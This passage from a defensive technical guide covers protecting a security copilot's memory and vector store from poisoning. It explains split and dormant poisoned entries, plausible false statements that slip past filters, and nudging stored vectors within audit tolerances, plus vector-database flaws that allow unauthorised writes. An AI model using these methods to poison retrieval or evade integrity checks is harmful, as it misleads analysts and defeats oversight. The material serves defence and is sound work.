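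Plainly worded false statements are even harder to catch. Karunanidhi tested a four-stage filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 false statements such as "You have 15 playlists" when the true number was 20. Nothing in the wording of such a statement distinguishes it from a true one, so the filter would already need the correct answer to reject it. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the agent's accuracy on a memory benchmark from 85% to 30%.

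### What filters cost when nobody is attacking

Almost everything a filter screens is harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks, running each condition three times. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless content withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match eight suspicious phrases | +0.7 | 0% | None |
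| Check the source | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Have a model screen each message | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Have a model screen each retrieved memory | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four together | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories judged |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points don't show a benefit either, because blocking one message changes what the agent stores afterwards, and the result for one conversation moved by 9 points even under the source check, which never blocked anything. An earlier version of the study reported that screening retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from running that condition on a different model.

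Accuracy also understated the harm from screening retrieved memories. The screen withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 such decisions found that the content justified only two. Another 26 had removed a memory relevant to the question, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those 26 cases.

These checks may do more harm in a SOC than they did in the tests. The test conversations were ordinary chat without source labels, so the source check had nothing to act on. Security notes are full of malicious commands and quoted phishing emails, which a phrase filter could easily mistake for an attack. In *MemPoison*, the filter for improbable text cut accuracy on clean tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%, and Gao and colleagues warn that such a filter can discard harmless web addresses, hostnames and code. A SOC would learn more by running a filter over a few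 months of its own tickets before letting it block anything.

### One entry at a time

A write-time filter has to accept or reject an entry before anyone knows which other entries the copilot will retrieve with it. An attacker could store three statements over several weeks: the training vendor is moving to a new mail platform, mail from the new platform may fail the old sender checks, and hrtools-courses.com runs on the new platform. Each could be true, but together they prepare the copilot to excuse a forged invitation. The filter can compare the third statement with the first two, but it has to check the first without access to the later statements or the eventual alert.

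The results in *MemPoison* support this most clearly for split attacks. The model that judged each entry reduced the success of direct attacks by 73%, dormant attacks by 75% and split attacks by 57%. The result for dormant attacks suggests that a delayed effect does not by itself make an entry look innocent. For example, a rule to copy an outside address on a report is suspicious as soon as someone writes it. A split attack works only if the copilot retrieves all the pieces together, and these attacks succeeded more often as the number of retrieved entries rose.

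One alternative is to check entries together when the copilot retrieves them. Because malicious entries look harmless individually, *A-MemGuard* compares the reasoning that different retrieved memories lead to. In a small test in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), it caught 7 of 14 poisoned entries but also blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones.

### Limiting what the store can hold

A SOC can also restrict what an entry can express. A feedback form could accept only a vendor, a sender domain, a verdict and an expiry date instead of free text. An entry in this form could not contain an instruction to the copilot or a remark about mail platforms. A program could also list every existing entry for the same vendor before admitting another. The protected fields in Agent Memory Guard have a similar advantage. The rule depends on which field a request tries to change, so an attacker who reads it cannot get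 round it by rewording the request.

Under this restriction, the analyst's exception for malware on the linked page would need its own field or be lost. The restriction also would not keep out the false address hrtools-courses.com, which fits the domain field as well as the genuine one does. The store may not need entries for facts that the company already keeps elsewhere. For example, the copilot could look up the vendor's current domain in the purchasing system when an alert arrives, although everyone who can edit that system could then influence the verdict.

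## Signing entries and recording where they came from

None of the filters in the previous section could reliably recognise a plausible falsehood. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that any fixed rule that checks only an entry's content during retrieval must have this weakness, because an attacker who adapts to the rule can write a fluent false statement that passes it. Signing instead makes it possible to check who approved an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature can also cover the entry's provenance, the record of who or what produced it, from which inputs, when and how.

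Few published defences work this early. Xu and colleagues found four papers on defences that protect the stored knowledge itself, and only two of them deal with admission and provenance. *D-RAG* decentralises provenance and access control, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* ties an answer cryptographically to its evidence. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passage behind it. The count is slightly low because the survey lists one of the schemes described below under confidentiality. Most of the other schemes described below appeared after the survey's cut-off in April 2026.

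### One signed entry, field by field

A signed record for the hrtools.com lesson might contain the fields below. The last column shows what an intruder with access to the database could change if the signature did not cover that field.

| Field | Value in the example | What the intruder could change |
|---|---|---|
| Text hash | SHA-256 hash of the lesson | The vendor's domain, or the exception for malware |
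| Author | The analyst's account | The name on the lesson, to make a guess look like a senior analyst's ruling |
| Source | The alert the analyst corrected | The evidence a reviewer would look up |
| Time written | 2 March 2026, 09:14 UTC | The lesson's age, so that it seems newer than a correction |
| Scope | Phishing alerts, human-resources mailboxes | The alerts it applies to, up to the whole company |
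| Expiry | 2 September 2026 | The date when the copilot stops using it |
| Entry ID and version | Lesson 118, version 1 | Its place, by copying it over another lesson or into another team's store |
| Embedding model | The model's name and version | The label that shows which other vectors it is comparable with |
| Vector hash | SHA-256 hash of the embedding | The vector, and with it the alerts that retrieve the lesson |
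| Algorithm | Ed25519, a common public-key signature | The method for checking the signature |

Signing a field does not enforce it, so the copilot will keep using an expired lesson unless a program compares the signed expiry date with the clock. An old version of a lesson also keeps its valid signature, so the verifier has to store the latest version number to detect that someone has restored an earlier one.

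The algorithm field needs particular care because a verifier that relies on it must read it before checking the signature that protects it. An intruder can then name a weaker algorithm that the verifier still supports. A safer verifier keeps its own list of keys, with one algorithm for each, and rejects any record that names a different algorithm for its key.

### Signing at write, checking at retrieval

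The analyst knows the text, scope and expiry when writing the lesson, but the vector exists only after the embedding service has processed it. One way to handle this is with two signatures:

1. The feedback form authenticates the analyst and shows the exact text, scope and expiry.
2. A program puts the fields into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that every system computes the same bytes.
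3. The analyst's key signs those bytes.
4. The embedding service checks the signature and computes the vector. It then signs a second record containing the vector hash, the model's name and the hash of the analyst's record.
5. The store saves both records beside the lesson.

When the company changes its embedding model, the service has to sign new vector records, but the analysts' signatures remain valid.

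The canonical form also has to mark where each field ends. If a program just joins the values together, entry 11, version 81 and entry 118, version 1 both become "1181", so a signature on one is also valid for the other.

At retrieval, a verifier stands between the store and the model:

1. It looks up the signing keys in its own list and rejects unknown or revoked ones.
2. It checks both signatures.
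3. It hashes the text and vector that it has just received and compares the results with the signed hashes.
4. It compares the scope with the alert, the expiry with the clock, and the entry ID and version with its own records.
5. It passes the lesson to the model, or quarantines it and notifies the SOC.

The verifier must also reject entries with no signature, or an intruder could bypass the check by deleting the signature. It should run before retrieval, as in Sharma's design, which ranks only entries that have already passed. If the retriever picks the *k* best matches first, an intruder can insert *k* unsigned texts that closely match an expected alert. The verifier then rejects them all, and the copilot receives no lessons.

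### HMACs for each entry

In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) attach an HMAC to every entry in a public knowledge base. They compute each HMAC over the entry's text and embedding, using a single system key. The system recomputes each HMAC when it initialises a user, and a mismatch triggers a rollback. A change made after initialisation could therefore go unnoticed until the next check. The security proofs assume that the attacker can reach only stored data, and that trusted hardware protects the keys while the system runs.

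SMSR computes its HMAC over the text, a session identifier and a timestamp, and checks it at retrieval. Sharma tested it on 15 business scenarios. Entries that an attacker inserted directly into the database produced the attacker's answer 93% to 100% of the time without a defence, and never with the check. This follows from the design, because the attacker had no key and the check rejects any entry without a valid HMAC. The HMAC doesn't cover the vector, so an intruder can alter a genuine lesson's vector to change which alerts retrieve it.

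The server also signs text that a malicious user submits through the normal interface. For this case, SMSR has a second component that limits the influence of any one entry. It retrieves the *m* best verified entries, then runs the model *n* times, each time with *k* of them drawn at random. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common group. If *t* of the *m* entries are poisoned, a single run avoids them all with probability

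*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For an odd number of runs, the probability that most of them include a poisoned entry is

δ = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)^*i* *p*^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

This is an upper bound on the attacker's success because a run with a poisoned entry may still give the right answer. With one poisoned entry among 20 and five runs of five entries each, *p* is 0.75 and δ is 10.4%; Sharma measured 8.0%. The same formula gives about 40% for two poisoned entries and 68% for three, so an attacker with a valid account gains a lot from submitting a few more lessons. A SOC would also pay for five model runs per alert, and the judge would have to recognise a malicious answer without knowing what the attacker had claimed.

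### VectorPin

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) introduced VectorPin in May. VectorPin uses a public-key signature. Each "pin" is a small record stored with an embedding. It contains hashes of the source text and the vector, the model's name and a timestamp, and an Ed25519 signature covers all of them. A company can add its own signed fields, but it has to write the code that enforces them.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Sharma | Wanger |
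|---|---|---|---|
| Method | HMAC | HMAC | Ed25519 signature |
| Covers the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the vector | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers the embedding model | No | No | Yes |
| Covers the time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers scope and expiry | No | No | Only as added fields |
| Who can check an entry | Holders of the secret key | Holders of the secret key | Anyone with the public key |
| Who can forge one | Holders of the secret key | Holders of the secret key | Holders of the private key |

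The last two rows matter most when several systems read the same store. With an HMAC, an intruder in any of those systems can forge lessons. A company can avoid this by having a central service do all the checking, but that service then has to be available for every retrieval.

A VectorPin verifier reports each type of failure separately. An unknown key or an invalid signature suggests forgery, and a vector mismatch suggests tampering. A text mismatch may only mean that someone updated the source document. The verifier always checks the signature, but it compares the text and the vector only if the caller supplies them. Wanger suggests checking only the signature at retrieval and comparing everything during audits. That is risky for a security copilot, because an intruder could change the text of the hrtools.com lesson and leave its pin alone. The signature would still pass, and the copilot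 could use the altered lesson until the next audit.

Wanger names several cases in which VectorPin fails:

- An attacker who obtains the private key can sign anything.
- An attacker who controls the signing pipeline can have it sign a malicious vector, including one that does not match its text.
- If someone changes a document before the embedding step, the service embeds and signs the changed version.
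- A pin copied to another collection along with its text and vector still verifies. A lesson meant for one team could thus appear in another team's store. VectorPin reserves optional fields for the collection, record and tenant, which prevent this if the company fills them in and checks them.

ThirdKey's *vectorpin 0.2.0* describes the VectorPin project as alpha, and the package page gives the same status to the project's connections to the LanceDB, Chroma, Pinecone and Qdrant vector databases. Wanger found no built-in provenance check in any of the seven widely used vector stores surveyed in May, so a SOC that wants signed entries will probably have to add the signing itself.

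### Provenance before the embedding

A document passes through several programs before it becomes a vector. A connector fetches a wiki page, a parser extracts its text, and another program splits the text into chunks. If an intruder changes the text between two of these steps, the embedding service will sign the result as usual.

The in-toto framework, originally built for software supply chains, covers these earlier steps. Wanger explains that each step produces an attestation, a signed statement of what happened there. A verifier can then reconstruct the sequence. For the wiki page, it would check that the text hash leaving the parser equals the one entering the chunker, and that the approved program signed each statement. This would detect text altered between the steps, but not a false sentence that an employee typed into the wiki, because every program handled that sentence correctly.

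C2PA, a standard for content credentials, attaches signed records of the capture device and editing history to images, video and audio. Wanger proposes similar credentials for documents. They could show whether a procedure manual came from its claimed publisher and who had edited it, but they would help less with tickets, logs and pasted emails, which normally arrive without credentials.

### Signed knowledge packs

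The schemes above sign one entry at a time, so they don't reveal whether someone has deleted an entry or restored an old copy of the whole store. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, October 2026) describes a scheme that signs a whole collection. Its knowledge pack contains documents, a search index and a manifest of the files' hashes. The publisher signs the manifest, and each device checks it before using the pack.

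They tested nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. A check of signatures and hashes alone caught an unknown signer, a modified passage and an index from a different build. It accepted the other six packs:

- an older pack
- a reissue of the current version
- an expired pack
- a pack for a different embedding model
- a pack signed with a revoked key
- a pack signed with a revoked key whose manifest named the current key

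A stricter verifier rejected all nine. It stores the installed sequence number, accepts only a higher one, and checks expiry, the embedding model and revocation. Verification took a median of 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the simpler check.

Suppose a SOC publishes its shared lessons in this form. Pack 41 contains the hrtools.com lesson, and pack 42 removes it after the domain lapses. A copilot that has installed pack 42 will reject pack 41 even though its signature is valid. But an intruder who can reset the copilot's stored pack number can bring the old lesson back. An intruder who blocks the delivery of pack 42 can keep the copilot on pack 41 until that pack expires, and the expiry check depends on a correct clock.

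Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a follow-up from November, describes a system in which different keys have different powers. A content key can add text, but replacing or deleting existing text requires signatures from a set number of editors. The complete verifier, which also uses a transparency log, rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update.

If the SOC requires two of three editors to sign a deletion, an intruder with one editor's key can't delete a warning about a lookalike domain. The rule gives less protection against poisoning, because one stolen content key is enough to add a lesson that lists hrtools-courses.com as trusted. It also slows the removal of a lesson that has just proved false. The SOC could let any one editor quarantine an entry at once and require the second signature only for permanent deletion.

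### What the manifest does not cover

A manifest protects only the items it lists, and many systems generate more text from those items. LightRAG, an open-source RAG system, uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from documents and write a short description of each. It later retrieves these descriptions along with passages from the documents.

A master's thesis from November, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), tested what happens to text that arrives this way in a knowledge base of British building regulations. A manifest recorded the official documents and their hashes, and a filter withheld every passage from a document not in the manifest.

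The experiment then left a genuine amendment out of the manifest. The filter withheld the amendment's passages as intended, but the answers did not become measurably less accurate. The amendment's wording had still reached the model through the graph descriptions in 14 of the 16 questions where this was measurable. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. The filter could not check the descriptions because they carried no record of their source documents.

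The thesis covers one version of LightRAG and one answering model, but other systems that index summaries could have the same gap. Suppose a crawler picks up a page claiming that the training vendor now uses hrtools-courses.com. The verifier may block the page while a graph description still connects the vendor with the new domain. The thesis recommends enforcing admission before indexing, so that the model never derives anything from an unapproved document. A SOC that indexes first would need to record the sources of every description and withhold any description with an unapproved source. If a description also has approved sources, the system would have to rewrite it using only those.

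### Who holds the keys

Wanger recommends keeping private keys in a key management service or a hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key. An intruder then can't copy the key, but one who controls the embedding service can still request signatures. The SOC should therefore restrict which programs can request signatures and watch for unusual numbers of requests.

Keys also need replacing from time to time. VectorPin lets old and new public keys overlap, so earlier entries remain valid while the company re-signs them. In SMSR, changing the secret key invalidates every older memory. A server could keep the old key to check old entries, but anyone who had stolen that key could then still use it to forge entries.

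Revocation, which withdraws trust from a key, is harder to get right. In their October study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found a flaw in their first version. It accepted a signature from any key in its trust store, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with a revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and pass both checks. The corrected version uses the named key for both checks.

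Suppose an intruder takes over an analyst's signing key in May and the SOC notices two weeks later. Revoking the key also casts doubt on genuine lessons the analyst signed in March. The SOC can't just keep everything dated before May, because the intruder can backdate forged entries. It needs separate evidence of when each entry arrived, such as an append-only log. Without that, someone has to review every lesson the key ever signed.

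Each agent that saves its own notes should also have its own key. If all agents and analysts shared one key, the SOC could not revoke a compromised agent's key without also losing the analysts' signatures. A triage agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email will sign the resulting note like any other, and the signature shows only that the note came from that agent. The verifier's list can therefore limit what the agent's key may approve, for instance only notes for one queue that expire after a month. Vortx AI's *emem*, a memory system for agents, takes a related approach and binds certain storage paths to individual Ed25519 keys.

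### Replacing an algorithm

Lessons and documents may stay in a store for years, and a signature algorithm can become unsafe in that time. Ed25519 is an elliptic-curve algorithm, a family that the industry has begun to replace with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. These replacements can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the version that runs in a few hours targets a weaker form of HAWK.

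Researchers at Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find the HAWK attack. They also used it to find a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that has fewer rounds than the full cipher. Similar work could one day expose a weakness in an algorithm that a SOC already relies on, perhaps with little warning.

A SOC can prepare to replace its signature algorithm by storing an algorithm identifier with every record and leaving room for more than one signature. When it changes algorithms, it adds a new signature that covers both the record and the old signature. It has to do this while the old algorithm is still secure, because once that algorithm is broken, it may be unable to tell a genuine old record from a forged one.

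VectorPin ties its algorithms to the protocol version, so changing an algorithm requires a new version. ThirdKey has released version 2, which has a format incompatible with version 1 and a separate verifier for older pins. That verifier is useful during a migration, but if it is still in use after the old algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge an entry in the old format. The SOC therefore needs a date after which it no longer accepts old signatures on their own.

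## Tampering with the vector database directly

The feedback form, the admission filter and the approval prompt all run in the application in front of the database, so someone who connects directly to the database bypasses all three. The application will also have no record of what that person adds, changes or deletes.

Signature checks at retrieval will still reject added or edited text, but on their own they can't detect a deletion, and some schemes don't sign the vector.

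### Flaws in the database software

Since November 2025, researchers and maintainers have disclosed several flaws that let outsiders or ordinary users write to common vector databases, so an intruder may not need a stolen password. The table lists five of these flaws by CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
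| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Administer the database without logging in | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 | 2.4.24, 2.5.21, 2.6.5 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Change data and credentials without logging in | Before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 | 2.5.27, 2.6.10 |
| Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45829 | Run code on the server without logging in | 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | No fix listed |
| Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45830 | Change another tenant's data after logging in | 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 | No fix listed |
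| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-24477 | Obtain the database's key without logging in | Before 1.10.0 | 1.10.0 |

Two flaws in Milvus involved authentication. NVD's *CVE-2025-64513 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one that let an attacker bypass every login check in the component that receives requests. Operators who can't upgrade at once can have a gateway remove a particular header from incoming traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the other, published in February 2026. A management port, open by default, offered all the database's functions without authentication. Upgrading to 2.5.21 or 2.6.5 fixed the first flaw but not the second. The OSV record lists no fixed 2.4 version, so anyone on that series had to move to a newer one.

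Tonglet (2026) reported in May, in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, that Chroma's Python server checks credentials too late when someone creates a collection. Before rejecting the request, the server loads an embedding model of the requester's choice, which may contain the requester's own code. By then the attacker controls the server process and can reach the stored data and any secrets on the machine, such as an HMAC key.

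The flaw still appears to have no patch. An independent researcher reported it in November 2025, and Tonglet's employer, the security company HiddenLayer, reported it in February 2026. According to Orca Security, another security company, the maintainers did not reply to HiddenLayer's first message or its follow-ups. Version 1.5.9 came out shortly before the public report, so it was unclear whether it contained a fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) lists 1.5.9 as affected, and none of OSV's records of the flaw lists an available fix. Version 1.5.9, from 5 May, is also the latest one on pepy.tech's *chromadb*, a page of download statistics.

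Tonglet recommends switching to Chroma's newer server, written in Rust, which doesn't have this flaw. But according to Chroma's configuration guide, the software has had no built-in authentication since version 1.0.0, and the server accepts connections on every network address by default. Operators who switch therefore still need to put a firewall or an authenticating proxy in front of the server.

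The other Chroma flaw concerns authorisation on servers shared by several tenants, meaning separate customers or teams. According to HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), the Python server looks up a collection by its ID without checking which tenant owns it, so a logged-in user who knows the ID can change or delete another tenant's entries. According to a comment in the code, the developers saw no need to filter by owner because the ID is already unique, but a unique ID doesn't establish that the user may write to the collection. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last updated on 28 October, still lists version 1.5.9 as affected.

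AnythingLLM is an application that answers questions from a company's documents. If a company had connected it to the Qdrant database with a key, anyone could obtain that key without logging in, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24477 Detail*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24477* states that the key gave full read and write access. In April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof-of-concept exploit existed. Upgrading to version 1.10.0 stops the leak, but a key already copied will work until the company replaces it.

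### Databases open to the internet

Attackers don't need a software flaw to get into some databases, because their owners have left them open. The security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet in April 2025. It requested a list of collections from each one, then their contents. 406 of them (35%) returned data without a login, and the others returned an authentication error or held nothing.

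Most of the 406 databases contained little beyond experiments, though some appeared to supply data to live chatbots. The survey measured read access, but a Chroma database without authentication also accepts changes. UpGuard therefore built a demonstration in which an attacker uploads misleading documents, deletes correct ones and replaces others with documents that send users to the attacker's own pages. The 35% figure excludes databases on private networks, where a SOC would normally keep its store, so it does not estimate how many SOCs have an open store.

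Tonglet used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found that 73% of the exposed Chroma instances ran version 1.0.0 or later. Tonglet doesn't give the number of instances. Orca Security reported that 73% ran vulnerable versions, which overstates the share because the unaffected Rust server has the same version numbers.

Two other investigations describe what open databases contain but give no totals. In an undated study of Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma, Orca Security found an index of support tickets that contained customers' passwords in plain text, and used the passwords to log in to accounts on other platforms. A SOC that indexes its own tickets could expose credentials in the same way. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports an open Qdrant database with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

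These advisories and surveys show that strangers could have written to many databases of the kind security copilots use, but not how often anyone has used that access to poison one. None of them reports that anyone altered a security copilot's store.

### Honest text with a false vector

An intruder who rewrites a lesson in the database will probably leave traces, since an analyst may read the new text or a signature check may fail. Changing only the vector is harder to notice. The retriever picks entries by their vectors, while the model and any human reviewer see the text, and an ordinary database does not guarantee that the two match. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the text-vector integrity gap.

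Suppose the store holds a warning that hrtools-courses.com is a lookalike domain, and also a genuine lesson that course invitations from the training vendor are harmless. The intruder moves the lesson's vector towards that of the phishing email they are about to send, so that the lesson ranks above the warning. If the copilot retrieves only one entry, it gets the reassuring lesson, even though the intruder hasn't changed any of the analysts' text.

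VectorPin's signature does not protect against an intruder who controls the embedding service, so an auditor has to embed the text again and compare the result with the stored vector.

An auditor can't require a stored vector to match the recomputed one exactly, because computers round after each addition, and the same sum can come out slightly differently when the order of the additions changes. That order can depend on the processor and on how many texts the model processes at once. In tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, none of the usual floating-point or 8-bit setups gave identical numbers under all conditions. Auditors therefore tend to accept any stored vector whose cosine with the recomputed one is at least some tolerance *t*, so an attacker can alter a vector within that tolerance and still pass the check.

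### The margin law

Treat every vector as having length 1, so that only its direction matters. For an alert *q*, let θ₁ be the angle between the alert and the entry that should rank first, and θ₂ the angle between the alert and the closest competing entry. The angular margin is the difference:

*m*(*q*) = θ₂ − θ₁.

The amount of room that a tolerance gives an attacker follows in three steps.

1. An auditor who requires a cosine of at least *t* accepts any vector within the angle α = arccos *t* of the honest one.
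2. The attacker turns the competitor's vector straight towards the alert by α, which reduces its angle from θ₂ to θ₂ − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ₂. No other permitted change brings it closer, because turning a vector by α can reduce its angle to anything else by at most α.
3. Provided θ₁ is above zero, the competitor now ranks first exactly when θ₂ − α < θ₁, which is the same as *m*(*q*) < α.

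The exposed share of a set of queries *Q* is therefore

*E*(*t*) = (number of queries in *Q* with *m*(*q*) < arccos *t*) / (number of queries in *Q*).

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. Its predictions matched the results of their simulated attacks on a set of 300 questions at every tolerance tested. A SOC can compute it from honest vectors and a record of past alerts, without running an attack.

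Even with *t* set at 0.99, an attacker can turn a vector by about 8.1 degrees (the arccosine of 0.99) and still pass the audit. If the warning lies 40 degrees from the alert and the reassuring lesson lies 45 degrees from it, the attacker can bring the lesson to 36.9 degrees, which puts it ahead of the warning. The warning would have kept its place if the margin between them had been 9 degrees instead of 5.

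At *t* = 0.999 the auditor lets a vector turn by only about 2.6 degrees, so the lesson gets no closer to the alert than 42.4 degrees and stays second. But an attacker who can also turn the warning's vector away from the alert moves it out to 42.6 degrees, and the lesson narrowly ranks first. Altering both vectors doubles how much the attacker can change the difference between their angles to the alert. The measurements below assume that the attacker alters only one vector.

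### How much a tolerance exposes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who work for a company that sells software in this area, measured the margins for questions about Wikipedia passages using two public embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The table shows the share of questions for which an attacker could displace the right passage from first place. In the last two columns, the attacker knows the target passage and other questions about it, but not the wording of the actual question.

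| Tolerance *t* | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (floating-point noise) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 (INT8 arithmetic) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

The exposure is high because the margins are small, with a median of 5.2 degrees for BGE-M3 and 7.4 for MiniLM. The 5-degree case above is therefore fairly typical. In phishing triage, the attacker writes most of the query, so the middle columns probably reflect a SOC's situation better than the last two.

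The tolerance for floating-point noise is the angle between the same model's outputs on two kinds of processor. Across five text collections, this tolerance left up to 5.5% of queries exposed. Most of those cases were harmless because the passage that moved into first place was an exact copy of the right one. Without the duplicates, at most 1.2% of queries in any collection were exposed.

INT8 arithmetic uses 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, which makes a model smaller and faster but changes its vectors much more. The researchers had to lower the tolerance to 0.904 to avoid rejecting legitimate vectors from such a model. They measured this value for MiniLM in one setup on a Raspberry Pi. The BGE-M3 figure in the same row is what an equal angle would allow, not a tolerance measured for that model.

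The law covers only queries where the right passage ranked first before tampering, which was 78% of the questions for BGE-M3 and 70% for MiniLM. It also treats each query separately, so one altered store would not necessarily displace the right passage for all the exposed queries at once. The attacker can't always choose which entry replaces the right passage. A copilot that retrieves five entries would still receive a warning that had slipped to second place, so the attacker would have to move more vectors to push it out of the results.

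The researchers measured the effect on actual answers in a test on the Raspberry Pi. They asked a small language model 100 questions that it could answer from the collection. The attacker had added an editorial note stating that the requested information was not available there, with a vector altered separately for each question to bring the note into the three passages that the model received.

| Check on the vectors | Questions for which the note reached the model | Correct answers | Refusals |
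|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.999 | 2 of 100 | 74% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.904 | 94 of 100 | 39% | 50% |

The stricter tolerance worked here, although it left a quarter of the questions exposed under the margin law. Bringing one fixed, off-topic note into the results requires a much larger turn than promoting a passage that is already close. The note also in effect told the model not to answer, and the researchers assumed that it had passed review. In a SOC, a reviewer might well question such a note, but would have less reason to question a true lesson about a training vendor.

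### Compressed indexes

Many vector databases save memory by storing short codes instead of the full vectors. A vector reconstructed from these codes differs from the original, so an auditor who compares recomputed vectors with reconstructed ones has to tolerate that difference as well.

Scalar quantisation rounds each number in the vector to one of 256 levels with 8 bits, or one of 16 with 4 bits. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and stores the index of the most similar pattern for each piece in a codebook, a list of typical pieces learned from data. Binary codes keep only the sign of each number. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each format at the largest difference they found among honest vectors, and applied the margin law to five collections and both models.

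| Storage format | Largest honest difference | Exposed queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary codes | 41–47° | 100% |

They then attacked a product-quantised index of 57,638 documents, built with FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 randomly chosen queries, the attacker took an irrelevant document that ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score, staying within the auditor's tolerance of about 38 degrees. All 60 altered entries passed the audit, and the altered document ranked first for 25% of the queries.

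This is well below the 100% that the margin law gives for the same index, because the law assumes the attacker can turn the closest competitor freely, whereas the attack used a lower-ranked document and could only choose from the patterns in the codebook. The search for good codes was also simple, so a more thorough attacker might do better. The flaw is in the tolerance, not in FAISS, which stores and searches vectors but does not audit them.

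### Checking the codes instead of the vectors

The proposed remedy, code-level verification, compares the stored codes with codes that the verifier computes itself.

1. The verifier embeds the entry's text with the agreed model and settings.
2. It converts the result to codes, using the store's codebook or rounding levels.
3. It marks a position as ambiguous if its own value lies so close to the boundary between two codes that floating-point noise could have produced the neighbouring code.
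4. It accepts the entry only if every stored code equals its own or, at an ambiguous position, equals the neighbouring code. Otherwise it rejects the entry and reports it.
5. It replaces the stored codes of an accepted entry with its own, a step called canonicalisation.

For example, suppose 8-bit rounding changes from code 17 to code 18 at the value 0.1. The publisher's machine computed 0.09999999 and stored 17, but the verifier computes 0.10000001 and gets 18. The verifier accepts the 17 because its own value is close enough to the boundary, and replaces it with 18. It would have rejected the entry if the stored code had been 40.

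Coarse codes make the tolerance check almost useless, but they help here because most values are far from a boundary, so a tiny rounding difference rarely changes the code. With product quantisation, at least 99.995% of unaltered vectors matched exactly across different processors. With 8-bit scalar quantisation and BGE-M3, only about 91% did, and the rest needed the allowance in steps 3 and 4. With a suitable allowance, the verifier accepted every unaltered vector in samples from three platforms, and it detected all 60 altered entries in the FAISS index.

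A verifier could overwrite all the codes without comparing them first. Retrieval would be just as safe, but the SOC would never learn that someone had tampered with its database. If the verifier compares the codes without overwriting them, an attacker can still choose between the two acceptable codes at each ambiguous position. In the tests, that choice displaced the right passage for at most 0.16% of queries.

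The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not control the verifier's code, model or settings, and the codebook comes from a trusted source. The store must also link each text to the right codes and must be protected after the audit. Before choosing the width of the ambiguous zone, the SOC has to measure how much results differ between its own machines. Many databases speed up searches with a graph that links nearby vectors, and an intruder who alters those links can still hide an entry whose codes are correct. The method also does not check whether the text is true.

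Checking an entry requires computing one new embedding. On an Apple laptop with an M2 chip, MiniLM embedded all 57,638 documents in 277 seconds on the CPU and 106 seconds on the GPU. BGE-M3 took 966 seconds on the CPU and 462 seconds on the GPU for 5,000 documents. A SOC with a few thousand lessons could therefore check the whole store overnight, or check each entry before the copilot can retrieve it. But on the Raspberry Pi, checking eight entries per second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%.

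### Ordinary defences

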